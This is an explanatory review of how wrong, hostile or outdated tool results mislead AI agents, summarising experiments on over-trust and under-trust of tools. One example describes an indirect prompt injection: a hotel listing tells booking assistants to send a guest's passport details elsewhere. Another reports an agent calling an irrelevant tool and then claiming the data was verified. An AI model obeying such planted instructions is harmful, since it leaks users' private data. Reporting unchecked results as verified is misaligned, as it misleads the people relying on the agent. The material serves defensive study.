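# How faulty, hostile and changing tool results affect AI agents, and how this is tested

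## How does a tool's answer shape an agent's next step?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. The model itself only produces text, but a program around it, called the scaffold, carries out the requests it writes, so the agent can search the web, query a database, edit a file or pay a bill. Each request is a tool call, and the response is an observation, or tool result. All the observations from tools and the systems behind them are together called environment feedback. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with its reasoning, actions and observations in order.

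An agent learns almost everything it knows about the current state of the world from tool results. These results can be wrong, missing, outdated or written by an attacker, but the agent still bases its next action on them. Researchers study this by altering the results and observing what the agent does.

### The loop

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room near an event venue in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night, and to email the confirmation to a colleague. The job takes four steps: search for hotels near the venue, check availability and price at one of them, book a room, and send the email.

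Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from the documentation for its Claude models, describes how a model calls a tool. The developer's program sends the model the traveller's request and a list of available tools. The model may first write some reasoning, for instance that it needs a price before it can book. It then produces a structured request containing the name of the lookup tool, the hotel and the dates, and stops, because it cannot run anything itself. The program runs the lookup and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer, and the program repeats the process until the model makes no more tool calls.

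The program resends the earlier messages each time, so a price that arrived at step two is still in the model's input at step four unless the scaffold trims it. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result is sent in a message with the role "user". It contains an identifier that matches it to the call, the content, and an optional error flag, which the developer's code sets. No field records whether the content is true, so "15 degrees" from a broken weather service looks the same as "15 degrees" from a working one.

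The model also does not sort the text it receives into trusted and untrusted parts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no built-in line between data and instructions. Developers tag text that came from a tool and train models to give it less authority, but the underlying mechanism does not enforce this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) adds that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can differ from the tags.

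### The same loop as a decision process

The formal version is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without seeing everything that matters. For a tool-using agent it comes down to two lines:

*h*ₜ = (*u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(*a* | *h*ₜ)

Here *u* is the task, *a*₁ is the agent's first action, *o*₁ is the resulting observation, and so on up to step *t*. Together they form the history *h*ₜ. The policy π gives every possible next action a probability that depends on the history, and the sign ~ means the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. In practice the policy is the language model and the history is its prompt.

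The agent never sees the hidden state *s*. In *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), *s* includes the user's real intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the health of every service. In the Lisbon case, it also includes how many rooms the hotel really has. Each action may change *s*, and each observation reflects *s* only partially and may distort it.

The second line does not contain *s*, so the real number of free rooms can influence the booking only through some observation. A room might be free, or it might be gone while an old database entry still lists it. If both cases produce the same history, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next action in both, and a more intelligent model could not tell them apart either. Another action, such as a lookup with a different supplier, can help if its result would differ between the two cases.

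An early observation can also affect dozens of later choices, because histories get long. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, put typical trajectories of frontier agents at 20 to 30 turns on one benchmark of real tool servers and 50 to 100 on a benchmark of everyday services. A turn here is one message from the agent, the user or a tool.

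### Why feedback helps at all

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its classic form of thought, action and observation. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples and let it search Wikipedia. On Fever, which tests fact-checking, the model got 60.9% right, compared with 56.3% when it reasoned step by step without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, tools did not raise its score, which was 27.4% with them and 29.4% without.

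Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But 23% of the failures with tools came from a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. The researchers also combined the methods. When the run with tools produced no answer within its step limit, the system took a majority vote over answers the model reached without tools. This combination scored 35.1%, higher than either method alone. It is an early example of a fallback, meaning what an agent can do without the tool's evidence.

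ReAct's best-known gains came in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without written thoughts. Both versions received observations, so this gap measures the value of writing out reasoning and has little to do with feedback. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation and attributes ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks.

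A year after ReAct, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite case in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking models to review their own answers without new information. Over two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. That last figure somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because this kind of signal protects every right answer from revision, and a second try after "wrong" improves even a guesser's score on a multiple-choice test.

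This has since changed. By late 2025, according to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes) had become the dominant way to teach models to reason and correct themselves. Earlier models may have been better able to correct themselves than they appeared. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of that gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training data that contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

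Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, then found gains when five newer models, all older than today's frontier, reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. The gains were largest where an answer is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, but slipped from 35.0% to 34.5% on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions.

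So the 2023 result no longer holds as a general rule. It still matters for agents because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer, but to find out whether a hotel in Lisbon has a room, an agent has to query a tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a faulty reply can leave the agent worse off than no reply.

### What can be wrong with a result

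Problems with tool results have three sources. The first is an accidental fault, an unintended breakdown such as a server being down or a program returning a corrupted record. The second is deliberate deception, in which somebody writes content to mislead an agent that reads it. This is usually done by indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page, an email or a tool result. The third is an exogenous event, a change the agent did not cause, which can make a result outdated even though the tool worked and the result was accurate when returned. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) counts delayed and outdated observations among the normal conditions of an agent's work, along with partial and uncertain ones.

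An agent should work around a broken tool, disregard a planted instruction and revise its plan when the facts have changed. It has to infer which case it is facing from the text of the tool's result alone.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies accidental faults in two ways that recur throughout this literature. A fault is explicit if it produces an error message or a timeout, and implicit if the result is correctly formatted but its content is wrong. It is transient if it disappears on a retry, and permanent if it lasts for the whole task.

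| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service temporarily unavailable" (code 503). Retry. | "Tool permanently removed" (code 410). Use another tool, or stop and report. |
| Implicit | One garbled record, correct on the next call. Notice it, then retry. | The same false data on every call. Notice it, then use another source, or stop and report. |

In the lower row, the agent must also notice that something is wrong, and how hard that is varies a great deal. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count after a delayed inventory update. All nine types of corruption in their benchmark leave some clue like this, for instance a missing field, an internal contradiction or a physical impossibility, but a plausible wrong price leaves none.

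Whether an error will last is also clearer in an experiment than in deployment. The experimenter decides in advance that a "too many requests" error will clear after one call. A deployed agent has only the error message to go by, and a real rate limit may last longer than the task.

### Reading and changing

How much harm a wrong result does depends on what the agent does with it. Wang and colleagues distinguish reads, such as a search or a lookup, which leave the outside state unchanged, from state-changing actions, such as altering a record or submitting an order. Deleting a mistaken read from the history fully undoes it, but editing the history cannot withdraw a submitted order. In their system, a small model therefore drafts steps and runs reads freely, and a larger model reviews the draft before the first state-changing action.

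An ordinary scaffold has no such checkpoint and does not delete bad lookup results from the agent's history, so a result that did no harm when the agent read it can later lead to a harmful purchase.

The division also determines when a retry is safe. Expedia Group warns companies that sell rooms through its system that a booking may exist even if the booking call ends in a gateway timeout, because the fault may have occurred before or after the booking was created. Partners should check for the booking before retrying, since repeating the call may buy a second room. Timeouts on other calls cause no financial loss, according to Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, and repeating a lookup takes only a moment.

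Agents can get some help from labels on tools. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets authors label their tools as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as able to make changes, destructive and unsafe to repeat. But labels can be false, just as a tool's output can, and Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that they are hints, which the receiving software must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

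### One booking, four bad answers

We can run the Lisbon booking four times, changing only what the availability lookup returns at step two. Steps one and two only read data, while steps three and four, the booking and the email, make changes.

In the first run, the lookup returns a 503 error, so the history now contains a failed call and no claim about rooms. The agent should try again and, if the service stays down, try another supplier or report back to the traveller. Nothing irreversible has happened. The risk is that the model will instead use a price it remembers from training and go on to book.

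In the second run, the lookup returns "1 room, €120" when the hotel really charges €210. The format is correct, no error flag is set, and the price is under the limit. A negative price would have given the agent a clue, but €120 is plausible. The agent has seen exactly what it would have seen if the room did cost €120, so it books. It could detect the error only through a further read, such as a price check on the hotel's own site. Without one, the traveller may owe €210 a night on a non-refundable rate, and the agent may email the colleague the wrong price.

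In the third run the room and the price are right, but whoever controls the listing has added a sentence to the hotel's description telling booking assistants to send the guest's passport details to a certain address. The tool has worked correctly, so a retry will return the same sentence. The agent should use the price and ignore the instruction, although both arrived in the same block of text. It is able to follow the instruction, because it already has an email tool for step four, and it could not recall the email once sent.

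In the fourth run, the lookup correctly returns "1 room, €140". The agent then asks the traveller to confirm, and while it waits, another guest takes the room. The history still contains the old answer. One more lookup just before the booking would show the change. If the agent skips it, the best outcome is that the booking system refuses the request. The agent then has to recognise that the refusal means the room is gone. If it treats the refusal as a temporary error, it will keep trying to book a room that is no longer available.

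## When is bad feedback worse than no feedback?

A person whose agent has a faulty search tool can switch it off and rely on what the model remembers, so the tool is worth using only if the agent does better with it than without it. A typical robustness experiment runs the agent once with a working tool and once with a corrupted one. The drop in score shows how much of the tool's benefit the fault destroyed, but not whether the agent would have done better with no evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents without the tool's results. In every set-up they tried, agents that received bad results throughout a task did worse than agents that received none.

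### One agent under three conditions

The agent follows the ReAct pattern and has up to eight steps, in which it can search a Wikipedia-like collection, look up a term on a page, or finish with an answer. The same search returns faithful evidence in the clean condition, misleading evidence in the corrupted condition, and no evidence about the task in the no-feedback condition, where the agent has to rely on what the model already knows. The prompt, available actions, step limit and decoding (the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text) stay fixed. Only the observations change, so any difference in scores must come from them.

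The no-feedback agent still works inside the loop, because asking the model directly, without tools, would also change its instructions, and instructions alone can change a score a lot. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama 3.1 model on questions about well-known facts. The model got 83.7% right from memory, 77.6% with clean retrieved passages, and 0% with passages that were true but irrelevant. In that last condition it declined to answer all 147 times, because its prompt told it to answer only from the passages, while the prompt for the memory run told it to use its own knowledge. The fall from 83.7% to zero therefore reflects the model following its prompt at least as much as any harm done by the irrelevant text.

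Each HotpotQA question comes with a set of pages, some needed for the answer and some included as distractors. Zhang and colleagues' main corrupted condition, "Shuffled", replaces whatever the agent asked for with off-target paragraphs from that set. These are real encyclopedia paragraphs, so the agent mostly reads true statements about the wrong subject.

HotpotQA answers are short phrases, scored by their word overlap with a reference answer:

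F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision *P* is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the agent's answer. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the agent answers "Obama", then *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The published scores are averages over all questions, multiplied by 100. Wrong and missing answers both score zero.

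### The scores

| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fever (% correct), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Fever (% correct), Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
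| School mathematics with a calculator (% correct), Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, scores are highest with clean search, lower with no search, and lowest with corrupted search. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, gained 13 points from clean search and lost 50 from corrupted search.

The calculator row comes from a pilot on 100 problems in which the tool's results were actually false. The tool shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong figure if the agent repeated the calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved about half the problems without a working calculator, but only one in seven with a calculator that gave wrong answers.

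An agent that picked Fever's labels at random would get at least a third right, but Llama-3.1-8B got 3.1%, so the agents were not just guessing after losing their evidence. They may have been persuaded of the wrong label, declared the evidence insufficient, or run out of steps. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when results were shuffled, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as floundering. Part of the drop may therefore come from agents that never settled on an answer, which is a milder failure for a user than a confident wrong answer.

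Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 without feedback is also suspiciously low for a model of its size, and may reflect how it handles an unresponsive search tool more than what it knows. Even Qwen2.5-7B did worse in the loop, answering 60 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly without feedback and 73 when asked directly. Switching the tool off entirely may therefore give slightly better results than the middle column suggests, which makes the corrupted tool look even worse.

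### Better search, subtler errors and a second chance

A poor search engine might have produced this pattern by lowering the clean score. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool that always drew on the pages needed for the answer. Its clean score rose from 44.8 to 54.9, while the other two scores barely moved, at 22.6 without feedback and 4.8 with shuffled results. Having the model write a short plan first did not help either. It then scored 47.8 with clean results, 16.5 with none and 0.2 with corrupted ones.

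Shuffled paragraphs are also a crude kind of error, so another version limited the search to the distractor pages in the question's packet. These pages are close to the topic and often mention the right people or places, much like the near misses a real search engine returns. With these pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, about twice its score with shuffled text but less than half its score with no evidence.

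The agent scored above its fallback in only one version, in which the first search returned a distractor page and every later search worked properly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 in that version, not far below its clean score. The damage in the table thus depends on bad results continuing after the first search.

### How reliable does a tool have to be?

The table allows a rough calculation of when a tool is worth using. Suppose a tool is wholly clean on a share *p* of tasks and wholly misleading on the rest, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in. Write *C* for the agent's score with clean results, *M* for its score with misleading ones and *N* for its score with none. The tool beats the fallback when

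*pC* + (1 − *p*)*M* > *N*, or *p* > (*N* − *M*) / (*C* − *M*)

The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA is (22.3 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7), or about 44%. For GPT-4o it is 49.9 / 63.0, or about 79%. A search tool that works on 60% of tasks would therefore raise Qwen2.5-7B's expected score from 22.3 to 28.8 but lower GPT-4o's from 52.7 to 40.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is 77% on Fever and 55% with the calculator. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA it is only 7%, because faulty results could barely lower that agent's score.

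A model with more knowledge has a higher *N*, so a tool must be more reliable to be worth using. Better resistance to bad evidence lowers that threshold. If GPT-4o had scored 40 instead of 2.8 with misleading results, its threshold would have been 49%. Whether unreliable tools become more or less of a liability as AI improves depends on which grows faster, knowledge or resistance to bad evidence.

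The threshold also depends on the question. A model cannot learn from its training data how many rooms a Lisbon hotel has free tonight, so *N* is close to zero and almost any lookup scores higher than answering from memory. But F1 gives a wrong answer and a blank the same score, even though a traveller charged for the wrong room is worse off than one whose agent reports that it could not find the answer. If wrong answers lost points, the threshold would be higher for an agent that acts on bad results but stops when it has none.

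The all-or-nothing assumption is strong, because real tools mix good and bad results within a task, and Qwen2.5-7B's 39.1 shows that an agent can still succeed after one bad result among good ones. The 44% is therefore a share of tasks, not of tool calls. GPT-4o's 79% is also imprecise, because with 100 questions each average has a standard error of up to five points. If its true clean score were five points higher or lower, the threshold would be 73% or 86%.

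### Captured early or worn down

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only the first search result and compared the damage with that from full corruption. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first result alone accounted for a large share of the total damage. GPT-4o mostly withstood a single bad result, but its performance collapsed after repeated bad results. The researchers call Qwen's pattern "concentrated anchoring" and GPT-4o's "distributed trust collapse". They use these terms as descriptions and don't claim to know the mechanism.

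The anchoring result is hard to reconcile with the 39.1 that the same Qwen model scored after a misdirected first search. The anchoring test measured success differently, counting a run only if its F1 reached 0.6, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. I would rely more on the contrast between one bad result and many than on the claim about Qwen's first step.

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from an agent's first step whether the run would fail. It used features such as the word overlap between the query and the title of the returned page, the length of the agent's first thought, and the number of hedging words. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85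 for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 0.75 for both when the shuffled runs, which were easy to spot, were excluded. On runs where only the first search went wrong and later searches could return good evidence, it fell to 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B, close to guesswork.

Hedging words and long first thoughts were associated with failure. The agent expressed doubt but still followed the bad evidence. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models that write out their reasoning (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*). They corrupted the numbers that a code-running tool returned, then read the reasoning in runs where the agent gave the corrupted number as its answer. Two Qwen3 reasoning models noted a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs, and mentioned the correct number in 73% and 64%.

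### Why rejecting bad evidence helped so little

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple fixes on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of search results corrupted. Warning the agent in its prompt that its tools might be unreliable raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other fix ran each query twice and passed a result on only if the two versions shared at least half their words. Otherwise, it told the agent that the search had found nothing. This check blocked every corrupted result, but it raised F1 by at most 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 1.7 to 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

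Catching every bad result helped so little because an agent that rejects a result has only its own knowledge to fall back on. At 70% corruption, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions the model could answer without tools, and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. Zhang and colleagues call such repairs "fallback-limited". They treat the evidence as suggestive, because the losses on the harder questions did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

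The check also rejected good results, which the count of corrupted results let through does not measure. At 30% corruption, both versions would be clean only 49% of the time, and the check accepted 51% of results. At 70% corruption it accepted 8%, although 30% of single searches would have been clean. The check would also have missed the calculator's error, because the calculator gave the same wrong figure every time.

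Checking works much better when the agent can do the task without the tool. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted one result from a mathematics tool on 31 problems that the models could mostly solve unaided. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. A compulsory review before the final answer brought both back to 100%. However, the fault disappeared on a retry, and in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs the agent got the right value by repeating the call.

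Sceptical prompts also helped modestly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Without them, six models adopted a false search result in 75.4% of runs and a false code result in 40.2%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut these shares to 70.0% and 30.4%. Telling them to compare results with their prior knowledge cut the share for search further, to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

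### Rarer faults and newer models

The matched-loop study returned only bad evidence, which real tools rarely do. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested a much smaller change, adding one plausible false document to a searchable collection and leaving every true record in place. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. The false document stated an answer outright, while the agent had to piece the true one together from several records, and GPT-5.4 made fewer searches when the false document was present. So one bad document can do great harm if it offers an easy answer. But the experiment cannot show that search was worse than no search, because it has no condition without search. Memory would also be of little use on its questions, which concern suppliers and ledgers written for the test.

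*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its pilot study took difficult web-research questions and removed every document that supported the answer, leaving irrelevant and deceptively similar ones. The score was the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts. All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tools, averaging 6.2% against 26.1%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with the search, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The results were unhelpful rather than false, so even a search that finds nothing useful can lead an agent to miss questions it could answer without tools. However, the condition without tools also changed the agent's set-up, so some of the gap may have the same cause as Fasolino's.

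The small samples make the exact thresholds less certain, but they matter less for the central finding. The 50-point gap between GPT-4o's scores with no evidence and with shuffled evidence is far too large to be chance, even with 100 questions. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024.

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test on 2026 models. They corrupted the results of web search, summaries written by a second model, and a code-running tool, and measured how often a corrupted result replaced an answer the agent got right without the tool. Across 14 models, this override rate averaged 56.4% for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. In a smaller search test with 90 questions, the rate was 36.5% for GPT-5.4, 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34.9% for Grok 4.6.

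An override rate covers only questions the model already knows, so it does not directly show whether the tool was worse than nothing overall. Other figures from Yang and colleagues put an upper limit on accuracy with corrupted search. Grok 4.6 answered 70.0% of the 90 questions correctly without search. With corrupted search, it gave the planted wrong answer to 48.9% of them, so it got at most 51.1% right. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 got at most 57% right, against 73.3% without search, and Opus 4.8 at most 65%, against 75.6%. For Sonnet 5, the limit is too high to show whether corrupted search was worse than no search. The prompts with and without tools differed, so this is not a matched comparison, but the results suggest that bad feedback can still be worse than none for models newer than those from 2024.

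Greater knowledge did not protect GPT-5.5 either. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked it about medical advice that has since been reversed and gave it one genuine but outdated document. It abandoned 74 of the 83 answers it had got right unaided. The test used a single prompt with the document attached, without an agent loop, and the wording of such prompts strongly affects the results. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, instructions to follow the document roughly doubled the rate of overturned answers, from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen.

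Some newer models resist corrupted results well with particular tools. Gemini-3.7-flash solved 94.0% of Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems without the code tool and adopted a corrupted result in only 8.3% of runs with the tool. In web search, where it could not redo the work, the same model adopted the false answer 41.1% of the time.

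## When do agents believe wrong results or ignore right ones?

An agent can accept a wrong tool result (over-trust) or ignore a right one (under-trust). No blanket rule prevents both errors. An agent that always copies its tools, for example, never ignores a right result but also never catches a wrong one. A good agent would weigh each result by the quality of the evidence. In most experiments so far, models have done this only loosely.

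### Memory against a passage

Researchers first studied the problem without agents, by putting a passage in the prompt that contradicted what the model remembered, which they call a knowledge conflict. Early experiments swapped one name for another in an otherwise true text, and models tended to keep their remembered answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this was because the edited texts were unconvincing, such as one in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument.

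The researchers asked each model a question without evidence and had it write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped questions where a passage did not support its answer, or where the model changed its mind on seeing its own background text. In the remaining questions, the model held its remembered answer firmly and a well-written passage contradicted it. The model then chose between the remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

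When GPT-4 saw only two passages that contradicted its memory, 8.9% of its answers that took a side kept to memory. With one supporting and one contradicting passage, 65.4% did. Xie and colleagues call this preference confirmation bias, which seems a little harsh because two equally credible passages cancel out, leaving a well-founded memory as a reasonable tiebreaker. The effect of passage order is harder to defend. PaLM 2 kept to memory 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when the contradicting passage did.

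*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the older and newer findings. Models answered from memory in 47% of cases with swapped names, but followed the text in 96% of cases with fluent contradictions. The paper attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence. Experiments by Fasolino and by Ahmed and colleagues showed that instructions also matter. Xie and colleagues' prompt told models to answer from the evidence, so some of the models' apparent trust in it came from following instructions.

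### Memory against a tool

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. The researchers wrote 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed five models answers from a broken calculator. Each answer had a changed digit, a shifted magnitude or a flipped sign. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the models' best results without a tool. Models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

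When models were given a broken calculator, a one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. Among models asked to reason before answering, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Models were also better at spotting wrong outputs than at answering correctly despite them. Without written reasoning or a warning, GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the problems with the broken calculator, but when it only had to accept or reject outputs, half of them correct, it judged 79% correctly. Models rejected an output more often when more of its characters were wrong, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less.

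Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on more natural errors from a simulated household robot, whose object detector might label a tomato as an apple. The models had to accept or reject the outputs of the detector and a movement planner. Their best F1 scores, which here balance missed errors against false alarms, were between 60 and 69.

Later studies have confirmed that silent faults are the hardest to handle, according to a comparison in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). They have also shown that models take plausibility into account. Yang and colleagues planted three kinds of false answer in search results. Across 14 models, agents adopted an answer that was outdated or easily confused with the correct one in 68.0% of runs, an invented name or implausible number in 36.9%, and an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6%.

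The six models that adopted false results from the code tool in 40.2% of runs did so in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For search, the two rates were almost equal. The agent had a tool in only one of the two conditions, so how the result was presented may not fully explain the gap. Still, *Tools Fail* placed the calculator's output directly in the prompt, and such tests may understate how much agents trust a calculation they requested themselves.

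Agents can also treat a tool's result as proof of something the tool doesn't check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task with physically impossible location data. None of the eleven models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, challenged the data. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that does not check whether locations are plausible, then reported the timestamps as verified.

### When a right answer turns wrong

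Over-trust is clearest when the agent had the right answer before the tool replied. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in a vision agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, which could call tools to read text, detect objects or crop an image. They made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after each call. In 309 sampled calls, the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. The agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%).

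Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate. Another model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of this judging disagreed on 35% of rows about whether an output could be checked or was correct. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool's error. A comparison with right answers that turned wrong after a correct output would help to separate those changes from the ones the error caused. The agent kept its right answer in the other 86% of cases, so it deferred to the tool much less than Yang and colleagues found in search.

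Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test with photographs of objects known to be present, so the labels were not in doubt. They inserted a false message saying that the detector had found none. The model's probability that the object was visible was 0.99 with a truthful message and 0.14 with the false one. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the second figure only to 0.46.

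Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, offer a simple model of such reversals. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong:

ρ = η + λ(ν − η)

Here η is the log-odds the model gives the right answer before using the tool, ν is the log-odds the tool's evidence supports, and ρ is their weighted average. The weight λ runs from 0 (ignore the tool) to 1 (rely only on the tool). Suppose a model is 90% sure of the right answer, the tool's evidence supports right and wrong answers equally, and λ is one half. The model ends up 75% sure. Zhao and colleagues prove that if η is at least as high as the expected value of ν, the best λ is zero. This conclusion depends on averaging the two log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, independent evidence that slightly favours the right answer still raises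 its log-odds, so it should get a small weight.

Qwen3-Coder-30B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.2% of the cases where its own support for the right answer exceeded the tool's, and in 0.5% of the others. Part of this difference is regression to the mean, since confidence that starts high has little room to rise. With the changes in confidence shuffled among questions of similar difficulty, confidence in the right answer still fell below one half in 10.2% of the cases where the model's support was higher, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

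A correct tool result can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one multiple-choice question, the model was 99% confident in the correct option, which accepted both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. After Python confirmed that the two were equal, the model switched to the option with only the number, again with 99% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also took misleading clues from harmful runs and presented each one in different ways, with tools switched off. Averaged over three models, a clue overturned the right answer in 49.8% of cases when it was presented as tool output, and in 19.1% when it came with a note limiting the tool's authority. The clue's text was the same each time, so the difference came from how it was presented. The researchers chose cases that had already gone wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

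### Right results that agents ignore

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for under-trust with 1,000 single-question tasks, split equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. The other 250 are control tasks, where the agent has the same tools but doesn't need them.

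Soni separates four failures. The agent may skip a tool it needs, call the tool but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool needlessly on a control task. The table shows seven of the 19 models. The first four columns are percentages of the tasks that need a tool and add up to about 100%, while the last is a percentage of the control tasks.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented output | Needless call |
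|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Most models rarely ignored a result once they had it. Outside the Llama family, the rate was 0.7% to 5.5%, while 12% to 29% of tasks failed because the model never made a valid call. For these models, under-trust mostly means answering without calling a tool, although formatting errors may explain some of the missing calls. Llama-3.1-8B called tools on nearly every control task yet ignored 30% of the results it needed, so frequent tool use is a poor sign of trust in tools.

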